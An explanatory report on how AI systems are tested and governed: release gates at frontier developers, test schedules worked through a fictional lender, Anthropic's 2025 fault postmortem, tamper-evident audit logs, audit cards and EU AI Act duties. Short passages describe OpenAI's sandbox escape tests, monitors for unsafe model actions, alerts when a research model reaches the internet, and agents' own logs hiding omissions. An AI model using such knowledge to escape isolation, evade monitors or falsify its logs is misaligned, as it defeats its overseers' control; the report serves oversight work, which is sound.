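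OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. Before deployment, OpenAI compares the model's test results with performance levels chosen in advance. These tests are proxies, so it also considers other evidence, such as expert red-teaming, before judging whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. In some cases, OpenAI has treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out.

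If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the company records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions in which they might no longer hold. This record draws on recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, and any available advice from outside experts.

The framework does not name the person who gives final approval, and refers readers to the decision-making appendix of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an outside assessment by an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, urges OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's leaders are therefore not bound by the advisory group's recommendations.

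As part of their oversight role, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and the board of OpenAI Ireland receive material changes to OpenAI's framework. The Irish board also oversees systemic risk under EU rules. The framework still lists the Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes, although OpenAI has dissolved the Preparedness team.

Letting leaders make the final decision is defensible because they answer for the whole company, but they are also under the most pressure to release. Under the 2011 bank guidance, by contrast, control staff had the authority to restrict a model's use. If a developer's leaders keep the power to override its safety advisers, they should at least have to give the board their reasons in writing before the release.

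The Future of Life Institute finds it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind makes the decisions, though it credits the company with extending its safety framework to manipulation, misalignment and the internal use of models. It recommends that the company establish clear decision-making authority, appoint an executive risk officer and arrange an independent audit.

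## When tests are run: schedules, triggers and release gates

An organisation has to decide when to run a test, as well as who answers for it. It can run tests before a release, after a change, at fixed intervals, and continuously while the system is in use. All the lender's figures below are invented.

The test before a release is usually the largest, because the team can freeze the version and nobody outside depends on it yet. It normally serves as a release gate, meaning that the team may not release the system until it meets the stated thresholds or a named person accepts the failure. Tests after a change can be narrower, because the team knows what it altered. Teams also run tests at fixed intervals to detect unannounced changes, and monitor live traffic, which can reveal cases the suite's writers did not anticipate.

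### Changes that call for a new run

The lender could keep a list like this one, so that nobody has to argue about testing on the day of a change.

| Change | What could go wrong | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Almost anything | The whole suite, with a fresh sample of explanations for underwriters to label |
| New prompt | A repair for one kind of applicant harms another | The whole automated suite, with underwriters reading some explanations |
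| New lending policy among the retrieved documents | The assistant cites the old rule | Items that depend on the policy, after an underwriter has corrected their reference answers |
| New version of the credit-record tool | The assistant misreads records, or carries on without them | Items that use credit records, and some in which the tool fails |
| New user group, such as business owners | The suite contains no such cases | New items for that group, then the whole suite |
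| Supplier update, announced or suspected | Unknown | The whole suite, compared item by item with the last saved results |

To choose the tests for a change, the team can read its requirement-to-test matrix backwards, starting from the altered part and looking for every requirement it could break. If nobody is sure, the team should run everything. For the lender, the automated items take little effort to run but underwriters' time is scarce, so the team mainly has to decide which explanations people need to read again.

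Software can start a test run whenever someone saves a new prompt or policy. But it won't start one when business owners begin to apply, or when the supplier alters the model without telling the lender, because neither changes the lender's own files. The lender should therefore check the mix of applications every month and keep running the suite on a schedule, even when everyone believes nothing has changed.

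### Testing on live traffic

Live applications arrive without reference answers, so the lender can't score the assistant's recommendations directly. It can track indirect signs, such as the share of applications refused or how often underwriters overrule the assistant. If underwriters usually overrule 4% of recommendations and one week overrule 9%, the assistant may have a fault, a new underwriter may be stricter, or the applications may be harder than usual. Running the fixed suite that day would help separate these explanations.

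Large services often release a new version to a small "canary" group first. This works less well for the lender, which receives about 190 applications a week. A 5% canary group would be about ten applications, and a fault that spoiled one application in ten would have a 35% chance of affecting none of them. The lender would do better to run the new version alongside the old one on every application, hide the new answers from underwriters, and read the cases where the two disagree.

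### How long a fault goes unnoticed

Suppose the lender runs its suite every T days, and a fault begins at a random moment between two runs. The next run is on average T/2 days away. If each run has an independent chance p of catching the fault, the lender needs 1/p runs on average. After the first of them it therefore waits through another 1/p − 1 intervals, which gives

average delay = T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

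With weekly runs and p = 0.5, the delay is 7 × (2 − 0.5) = 10.5 days. At 10,000 applications a year, about 290 applicants would pass through the faulty system in that time, and more while the team looks for the cause. A suite certain to catch the fault would cut the delay to 3.5 days. Running the original suite daily would cut it to 1.5 days, at seven times the cost.

If the budget is fixed, more frequent runs have to be smaller. Suppose the lender can run 300 items every 30 days, drawn afresh for each run from a large pool. The table compares three ways of dividing these items into runs, using two faults. The first fault makes the assistant cite a prohibited ground in 1% of cases, and a single failure raises the alarm. The second lowers its accuracy on income from 95% to 90%. Even a sound version gets some incomes wrong, so for this fault the lender sets the alarm at four failures out of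 10, nine out of 70, or 22 out of 300, depending on the size of the run. Each of these thresholds keeps the chance of a false alarm in any 30 days to 5% or less.

| Schedule | Prohibited ground: chance of catching it per run | Average delay | Lower accuracy: chance of catching it per run | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 items every day | 10% | 10 days | 1.3% | 78 days |
| 70 items every week | 51% | 10 days | 26% | 23 days |
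| 300 items every 30 days | 95% | 17 days | 95% | 16 days |

Frequent small suites are better for rules that must never fail, although running them daily instead of weekly gains almost nothing. The large suite is better for an average score, because ten items are too few to distinguish bad luck from a real decline. The lender could still run ten income items a day if it judged the last 30 days' results together, but checking that total every day would raise the risk of a false alarm.

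The formula also assumes that a run's chance of catching the fault doesn't depend on whether earlier runs missed it. That assumption fails if the suite has no cases that could reveal the fault. For example, a suite without any joint applications will never catch a fault that affects only joint applications, even if it runs every hour.

### What Anthropic's evaluations missed in 2025

In August and September 2025, three infrastructure faults made the answers from Anthropic's Claude models worse. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains the faults and is unusually detailed about why its testing failed.

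The first fault began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were misrouted. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. The fault affected some users much more than others, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. Anthropic deployed a correction on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began.

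The second fault came from a wrong setting introduced on 25 August. It sometimes gave high probability to tokens that did not belong, so a user who asked a question in English might see Thai characters in the answer. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third fault dated back to at least December 2024, when Anthropic added a workaround after finding that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token. In late August 2025 its engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. That fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model settings, and could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic reversed the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September.

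Anthropic already ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released changes to canary groups. It gives several reasons why these were not enough. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so an answer affected by a fault could still be correct. The evaluations were noisy. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. Users had been complaining since early August, but the company had no clear way to connect their reports to particular changes.

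The chance that a benchmark catches a fault can change greatly while the fault lasts. By a rough calculation, about 2.4 of every 300 test requests sent through the live service in early August would have reached the wrong servers. If one in four of those produced a wrong answer (an assumption, since Anthropic doesn't report how much quality fell), the fault would have added an average of 0.6 errors to a test on which a good model might already make 15. At the peak, when 16% of requests went to the wrong servers, it would have added 12, for a total of about 27, enough to set off the lender's alarm at 22.

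Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish a working installation from a broken one, and added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It also committed to running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. These changes suit the faults well, particularly the continuous evaluations, because a test on a separate server could not have revealed the misrouting. But the postmortem contains no test of whether the new evaluations would have caught the three faults sooner.

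The rate of misrouting also depended on the route to the model, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's. A customer such as the lender should therefore test through the same route as its applications and repeat the failed test on every route before closing an incident. On 12 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status notices, reported mitigations for each fault and no ongoing issues. But according to the postmortem, the company finished rolling out the routing correction to its own platforms and Google's only by 16 September, and had still not finished on Amazon's when it published the postmortem.

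### Agreeing on changes and their tests in advance

When a manufacturer applies to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to market a medical device, it can include a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how they will be tested. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.

The FDA's current guidance for devices that use AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The agency published it in August 2025, after an earlier version in December 2024 (National Law Review, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, 2025). The FDA's parallel guidance for medical devices in general was still a draft in May 2026.

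A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change, including data management and retraining. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that the protocol should include predefined acceptance criteria. The guidance also has a flowchart and examples for deciding when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

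The lender isn't subject to these rules, but it could borrow the method. Its plan might allow the team to adopt a newer dated version of the same supplier's model. The protocol would require the team to run the whole suite on the new version. The new version would pass only if it cited no prohibited ground in 300 items and there was strong evidence that its accuracy on income had fallen by no more than 2 points. The team would also have to run both versions side by side for two weeks, and the protocol would specify who can restore the old one. The impact assessment might include the risk that the grader's error rates would change, so underwriters would label a new sample of explanations. Letting the assistant send refusals without an underwriter would fall outside the plan and need a new decision by the head of lending.

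The main advantage of a plan is that people agree on the test before anyone has an interest in the result. It also saves time, so the team is less likely to skip testing small changes. However, a plan covers only changes that someone can foresee and control, so it doesn't help with a supplier's unannounced update. Small permitted changes can also add up, so the lender should compare each new version with both the first approved version and the previous one.

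### Gates and intervals at frontier developers

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, can also do damage before release, while staff are still training or trying them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing and frequency of evaluations as a common element of developers' safety policies, with tests during training, before deployment and after deployment.

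OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment to staff and external deployment. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review each time before the model moves to the next stage.

| Stage | Main protection | Tests |
|---|---|---|
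| Research | Isolated computers, without live internet access during training | Teams of OpenAI's own models try to break out |
| Use by staff | Model behaviour, automatic filters and monitoring | Before this stage, whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions |
| Release to outside users | The same, with investigation of misuse afterwards | Before release, further safety tests, a review of alerts from staff use and, for the most capable models, outside testing |

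The gate before staff use matters because a model that passes it gains access to the internet, OpenAI's source code and its internal messages. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes two kinds of test at this gate. One kind checks for a particular failure, such as getting round a security restriction, and the other replays records of work done with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave. Replaying real work is a sensible way to find faults that test writers did not foresee, though it can't reproduce tasks that only a more capable model would receive.

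OpenAI also monitors all activity by its frontier research models and all internal use that involves tools. If a research model reaches the internet, the system automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work. This allows a much faster response than any scheduled test could, but it adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

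Some gates apply earlier. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches its Critical capability threshold, even if the company has no plans to deploy it. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting that framework. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. The ideal is a full safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation, but OpenAI describes that as an aspiration.

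Anthropic combines gates with a regular schedule. According to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company publishes a system card (a report on a model's tests and behaviour) with each release and a broader risk report every three to six months. The risk reports are part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still the latest version on 2 December. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, also has a section on the review before staff begin using a model.

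There is some evidence that the companies hold models back. OpenAI has delayed models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. These decisions are better evidence than a written promise, but they don't show how often an unsafe model passes a release gate. The companies also set their own criteria and can change them, whereas EU law requires providers of high-risk systems to specify how often they will test.

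Tests run every several months are too infrequent to be the main check on a model in use. By the delay formula, even a perfect test run every six months would detect a new fault an average of three months after it appeared. Scheduled reviews are more useful for checking whether the company's earlier reasoning still holds. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models, and reassesses the framework at least once a year. Between these dates, it may run lighter evaluations when it updates a model or has reason to think the risks have changed.

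OpenAI must also update a report under the framework if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for example after further training or a serious incident. But at the six-monthly review it can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. The last exemption saves work on a report that few people would need for long, but it should expire on the planned release date, because the new model may be late and the older one may stay in service after the new one appears.

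## The records that let an outsider check a test

If the lender says only that its assistant passed its tests before release, an outsider cannot check the claim, because it leaves out the version, the tests and the pass mark. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) calls a claim auditable if it fixes four things before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the rule for deciding, and the records needed, including who writes each one. The records may then support the claim or contradict it, or leave it undecidable if a necessary record is missing.

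Zhao mainly discusses what agents do in service, but the same approach works for tests. The lender could claim that the version it released on 1 June named the deciding fact in at least 95 of 100 explanations in the test run of 4 May. An outsider with the right records could check that claim and would find it false.

### What a run should leave behind

The fictional record below continues the case in which the lender's supplier is withdrawing its old model and the replacement has failed a test. The repair has now failed too, and the head of lending has granted the 30-day exception.

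| Entry | Record of the run on 4 May 2026 | What nobody could check without it |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Supplier's model dated 15 April, prompt 31, lending policy 14 (with a digital fingerprint of the file), credit-record tool 2.2 | Whether the lender released the version it tested |
| Settings | Temperature 0.3, at most 400 tokens per answer, one run per item | Whether the assistant has the same settings in service |
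| Suite version | 3.1.0, with the identifiers of all 600 items | Whether someone removed difficult items |
| Inputs and outputs | 700 application files and answers, including 100 files that the tester ran a second time unchanged | Whether the scores match what the assistant wrote |
| Grader | Grading model dated 2 March, with instructions 5, then instructions 6 after a correction | Whether a score changed because of the assistant or the grader |
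| Scores | Income: 193 of 200 correct. Prohibited grounds: none in 300. Paired files: 4 mismatches in 100, against 3 in the unchanged repeats. Deciding fact: 88 of 100, then 89 with the corrected grader | Which applications failed, and whether the totals add up |
| Errors and reruns | Six requests timed out, and the tester repeated each one once. No other runs | Whether the team kept trying until it got a better score |
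| Thresholds | Income: 190. Prohibited grounds: no failures. Paired files: at most 5 more mismatches than in the repeats. Deciding fact: 95. The head of lending set all four on 12 January | Whether someone lowered a threshold after seeing the result |
| Decision | 29 May: the head of lending refuses a full release and gives reasons | Who answers for the decision |
| Exception | 1 to 30 June, explanations for single applicants only. An underwriter reads 50 a week, the product manager leads the repair, and the chief risk officer countersigns | Whether the lender kept to its own limits |

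The lender has to save the outputs during the run because it may not get the same answers later. If it kept only the scores, an auditor who doubted a grade would have no output to check it against.

The record also keeps both scores for the deciding fact, from before and after the suite owner changed the grader's instructions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to document each change to their procedure, the reason for it and its effect on the results. If only the 89 were on file, an outsider wouldn't know that the instructions had changed after the run and couldn't ask whether the change was fair.

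Many organisations hold this information, but not in one place. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a bank whose AI assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank needs to know which model, prompt and settings the customer met and who had approved them, but it has to search experiment trackers, configuration files and emails. The researchers propose recording approvals and time-limited waivers in the same log as the technical events. An organisation could then use software to block any release without a logged approval. They acknowledge that such a log shows the order of events but not what caused them, so the bank would still have to find out why the assistant gave bad advice.

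These records have no settled standard. NIST wrote in January 2026 that consistent practices for transparent and reproducible evaluation were "only beginning to emerge". According to Zhao, ISO/IEC's standard on AI logging was still a final draft in September.

### What Inspect logs by default

Inspect, an open evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), produces much of this record automatically. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect writes a log for every evaluation, including failed and interrupted ones. Each log records the model and its settings, the overall results, and each item's input, expected answer, output and score.

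The full list of fields in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* also includes item identifiers, software versions, errors, retries and any settings changed during the run. Inspect records which saved version of the test code it used and whether the folder contained unsaved changes. If it did, the code that ran may differ from the saved version.

To save storage, Inspect by default keeps the raw requests and responses only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that produce errors. This is usually enough to confirm that the software is sending the right request, but the auditor might not be able to see a fault that altered a later request. The lender should therefore turn on full logging for release tests.

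Inspect has a function for correcting scores that keeps the original value and can record who changed it and why. When someone retries a failed run, Inspect creates a new log and leaves the old one in place. However, a user can load a log, change it and save it over the original. The correction history therefore helps colleagues understand one another's changes, but it doesn't prevent someone from hiding a change.

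A run also has no fields for a pass threshold or a release decision. The lender could add them as free-form notes, but it seems better to keep them in a separate log that the test engineer can't edit.

### Protecting the log

An append-only log allows people to add entries but not to change or delete them. Many such logs use a hash chain to reveal tampering. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, which changes if the data does. For each new entry the software calculates

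hash of entry i = H(hash of entry i − 1, contents of entry i)

where H is the function that produces the fingerprint. If someone changes the score in entry 40, its hash no longer matches, and they would have to recalculate every later hash to hide the change.

*AuditWeave* (2026) describes a hash-chained log that adds only tens of microseconds per event. In 2,000 randomised trials, its checks detected every change the researchers made to a finished log, including modified, reordered, inserted and deleted entries.

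Recalculating a simple hash chain is not enough to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated a log, although Ojewale and colleagues write that it is. The chain in *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for assistants that view a user's screen, still passes its check after someone cuts off the latest entries. A person with full control of the log can also rewrite all of it and recalculate the hashes. *aiAuthZ* (2026) notes that an auditor can detect this only by comparing the log with a hash stored elsewhere. The lender could send its latest hash and the number of entries to an outside auditor every evening. The auditor could then detect both kinds of tampering with anything logged by that time.

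A hash chain cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another tamper-evident design, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain on that log revealed none of them, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28.

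Zhao also proves the general point that a log alone can never establish that an agent always followed its policy. Two histories can have identical logs even if the agent followed the policy throughout one and, in the other, broke it once and left that action out of the log. Anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict on both.

A team that ran the suite once and a team that ran it twice and reported the better result could hand over identical records, so the lender needs a record kept by someone outside the team. If the lender tests through a separate account and each file takes one request, the supplier's usage report for 4 May should show 706 requests, made up of 700 for the files and six for the repeats after timeouts. If it shows about 1,400, someone has probably run the suite twice.

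### Access, privacy and retention

The test engineer's software needs permission to add entries, but nobody who builds or tests the assistant should be able to delete them. Ojewale and colleagues suggest also logging each export of records, so the organisation knows who inspected which evidence and when.

Keeping complete records conflicts with privacy, because the lender's test files contain people's wages and debts. Ojewale and colleagues propose putting hashes and redacted summaries in the main log, with a pointer to fuller records that fewer people can open. The design in *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of every event by default and lets the operator disclose them one event at a time. The lender could also write files for fictional applicants, but these may be tidier than real applications and therefore less difficult.

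Retention limits raise the same conflict. In *aiAuthZ*, the software erases an entry's encrypted contents after the retention period but keeps its hash and the outcome, so the chain can still be verified. This protects the applicant, but an auditor can then confirm only that an explanation passed, not whether it should have.

The lender should therefore set separate retention periods for contents and outcomes. It could keep the contents until the version is no longer in use and the time for complaints about its decisions has passed. It could keep scores, thresholds and decisions for longer. The law may set a minimum period, as it does for the signed test reports of high-risk systems in Europe.

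The run record also contains the 60 hidden income items, so the lender should give developers only the open items and the totals for the hidden ones. For outsiders, the lender could publish a hash of the suite before the run and let an auditor inspect the items later under supervision. A matching hash would show that nobody had swapped the items, but it would not show that the items were good.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to the whole system. The model runs on isolated hardware, which signs a statement of what it loaded. An outsider can then verify, without seeing the model, that the agency used the approved model, scoring rubric and prompt, and that nobody altered the output. A lender that rents its model could use this method only if the supplier offered it.

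### Audit cards and evaluation cards

The lender's run record would still not show whether the validator was independent or had enough time. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard six-feature summary of this context. Auditors should also state their justifications, assumptions and limitations throughout.

The researchers designed the card by reviewing 25 papers and interviewing ten experts. They then scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, all published between 2023 and early 2025. They gave each feature 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information.

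| Feature | What the card should report | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor identity | Expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Scope | The version, the purpose of the test and when the results expire | 1.25 |
| Methodology | The procedure and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Resource access | Access to the model, and the time, money and computing power available | 0.35 |
| Process integrity | Who chose and paid the auditors, and any conflicts of interest | 0.15 |
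| Review | Who checked the work, and how to send corrections | 1.10 |

The overall average, including justifications, assumptions and limitations, was 0.86. No report explained what would make its results out of date. Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 laws, standards and company policies, and found that only eight called for reporting on process integrity and two on resource access. These gaps may partly explain the low scores for those features.

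The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the tests. A report could earn full marks for review by admitting that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why. The scale is also coarse, and practice may have changed since early 2025. Still, the low score for process integrity reflects a serious gap in disclosure, because readers need to know who paid for a test that produced a favourable result.

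An audit card for the lender might state that the validator reports to the chief risk officer, spent four days on the review and could not inspect the rented model. It would also state that the results expire if the model, prompt or lending policy changes.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a system for published benchmark results. The system combines information from several public sources and shows readers what is missing. The researchers based it on a review of 52 papers, chosen from 748 candidates, and on interviews with technical and policy specialists (ten according to the abstract, twelve according to the main text). By June 2026 they had applied it to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results.

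In a study of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting that an outsider would need to repeat the test. For most benchmarks the study checked only two settings, temperature and maximum answer length, so even the other 3.5% may be hard to reproduce. In the study's 180 cases where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers gave on average none of the basic settings and the outside evaluators gave 16.6%.

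The median benchmark had 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in, or about three out of 28. That figure may exaggerate how poorly benchmarks are documented, because the system takes much of its information from automatically generated summaries, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. A benchmark with a detailed paper could score badly because nobody had yet processed the paper. Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps to public reporting rather than their system, but both probably contribute to the low median.

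Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences may be due to chance, which was not accounted for in the comparison. Even so, a lender choosing between suppliers should ask for the settings used to produce a published score before relying on it.

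### Running a proof drill

An organisation may not discover that its records are incomplete until someone asks for them. Kostakis Bouzoukas, a technology manager, proposes a regular exercise to find out sooner in *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, published in The Regulatory Review. A team takes one recent case that an AI system influenced and tries to rebuild it from the records within a time limit. The limit depends on the risk, and Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work.

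The finished file should contain four things:

- a timestamped account of the input, the output, any human changes and the action taken
- the system in force at the time, including its version, instructions, settings and approvals
- the main information behind the outcome, and where it came from
- the people responsible, the checks they made and any changes that followed.

Suppose the lender's internal auditor holds a drill on 22 June. The auditor chooses the case, since the team might pick one with tidy records. It is a refusal from 16 June, and the applicant applied alone, so under the exception the assistant was allowed to write the explanation. An underwriter, the product manager and the test engineer have 72 hours. (This case is also invented.)

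They quickly find the application, the assistant's recommendation and the letter that the underwriter approved 33 minutes later. But the software saved only the final version of the letter, so nobody can tell whether the assistant or the underwriter added the deciding fact it names. The lender could therefore be crediting the assistant with corrections that its staff made.

The model, prompt and settings match the run of 4 May. The lending policy is harder to trace, because the live log records it only as "current policy" and someone replaced that file on 18 June without keeping the old one. The run record has a fingerprint of policy 14, but the team has nothing from 16 June to compare it with. According to the letter, the applicant's debts exceeded the limit for their income. The credit record shows the debts, but the limit was in the missing file.

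The records of responsibility are in order. The signed exception is on file, and the underwriter's log shows 50 explanations read that week, as the exception required.

The auditor should not conclude from the missing file that the lender used an untested policy. Zhao would call the claim undecidable and report the missing file as a separate record-keeping failure. Bouzoukas treats an incomplete file as a sign of a weak control, not as proof of wrongdoing, and calls for a repair and another drill.

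The product manager has the software save each draft and a fingerprint of the policy with every application, and keeps all old policy files. A month later, the auditor chooses a new case. The changes don't restore records the lender failed to save for earlier applicants, so if one of them complains, the lender may still be unable to show which policy the assistant applied.

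## What European law requires of testing for high-risk systems

From 2 December 2027, lenders in the European Union will need records like these to comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess whether individuals are creditworthy. These duties cover when providers test their systems, how they set thresholds, who is responsible for the results and what records they keep.

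A system can be high-risk under the Act if it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, law enforcement or credit assessment. AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, is also high-risk if a failure could endanger people and the product needs an outside safety assessment.

Most testing duties fall on the provider, which is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. If the lender operates in the EU, it is the provider because it built the assistant for its own use, even though it rents the model. The model's supplier has separate duties if the model is general-purpose. Under Article 25, the lender and supplier must also agree in writing on the information and technical access the lender needs in order to comply. The lender could use this agreement to secure dated model names and notice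 of updates.

Article 6 exempts some systems that do preparatory work, but never those that profile people. The lender's assistant profiles applicants because it evaluates their finances from personal data, so the exemption would not apply even if the assistant only prepares a decision for an underwriter.

### The testing duties

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers to test a high-risk system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. The tests must help the provider choose measures against risk and must ensure that the system performs consistently. The provider must also judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall.

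The Act sets no pass mark and does not define "probabilistic threshold". The term most naturally means a limit on how often the system may fail, such as the lender's rule that 190 of 200 incomes must be right. But a score of exactly 190 would not show that the true rate is at least 95%, so the lender should also state how much uncertainty it accepts. For prohibited grounds, it could record that a run with no failures in 300 items only shows a failure rate below about 1%, or 1.5% if the two files in each pair always behave alike. Meeting either figure would not make any discriminatory refusal lawful.

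Article 15 of the amended AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). In the instructions for use, the provider must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and must withstand attempts to manipulate it. In the run of 4 May, the assistant stated income correctly in 193 of 200 files. The lender could report this in its instructions to underwriters as 96.5%, with an interval of 93% to 98%, and explain that the suite contains more difficult files than a normal week does.

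The European Commission's *Article 17* requires a provider to have a quality management system, meaning written policies, procedures and instructions for keeping its systems compliant with the law. The system's 13 required elements include procedures for testing before, during and after development, the frequency of those tests, record-keeping, and an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff. Smaller providers may do this more simply, provided they keep the necessary rigour.

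Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe the test procedures and data, and to include test logs and reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Under Article 18, the provider must keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes into service.

The lender already does much of this, but its programme has gaps.

| Duty | What the lender has | What it still needs |
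|---|---|---|
| Test before release against thresholds set beforehand (Article 9) | Thresholds set on 12 January and a run on 4 May | A written reason why each threshold suits decisions about loans |
| Perform consistently (Article 9) | 100 files that the tester ran twice | Repeated runs of the other items, and a threshold for consistency |
| Declare accuracy (Article 15) | Scores for income | Instructions that give underwriters the scores and explain them |
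| Withstand faults and attacks (Article 15) | 40 applications designed to elicit a prohibited reason | Items in which the credit-record tool fails, or a document contains hostile instructions |
| Set test procedures and their frequency (Article 17) | A protocol, a monthly run and a list of changes that call for a new run | One approved procedure that brings these together |
| Define responsibilities (Article 17) | Six jobs with named holders | Someone to report serious incidents and deal with the authorities |
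| Keep signed logs and reports (Annex IV) | A run record signed by the test engineer and a validation report signed by the risk analyst | Accuracy figures for particular groups of applicants |

If the lender is a bank, complying with the governance rules in EU financial law counts as having most of the quality management system that Article 17 requires. The exceptions are risk management, monitoring after release and the reporting of serious incidents. The bank must still test its system, because Articles 9 and 15 and Annex IV still apply.

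The lender's 30-day exception would also be harder to justify under the Act. Article 9 does not expressly forbid a provider from releasing a system that has missed one of the provider's own thresholds, but the head of lending would have to show that the limits on use and the weekly checks made the remaining risk acceptable. The lender could not use an internal exception to avoid any of the Act's requirements.

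### Testing for discrimination with protected data

Article 10 requires the data in a test suite to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The provider must also check the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination.

The lender cannot use its paired files to detect different outcomes between groups, and comparing those outcomes may require knowing real applicants' ethnic origin or religion. EU data protection law generally restricts the use of such information, but Article 4a, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added to the Act, allows providers to use it where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

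Before using the protected information, the lender must establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It may not pass the information to anyone else, so the lender would have to keep it out of the application files it sends to the model's supplier. The lender could run these files through the assistant, then compare the recommendations with the protected information on its own computers.

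The lender must delete the protected information once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, but it must keep the test report for ten years. It should record the method, the size of each group and the results before deleting anything, because a later auditor will not be able to repeat the comparison.

### What EN 18286 covers

In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced EN 18286:2026, the first standard written to support the Act. CEN and CENELEC are two of Europe's official standards organisations. EN 18286 describes a quality management system for AI providers and is aimed mainly at Article 17. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, a notice in the EU's Official Journal brought it into effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October.

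Once a standard is cited in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers, unless they find evidence to the contrary. Providers may use other methods, but must then show that those methods are sufficient.

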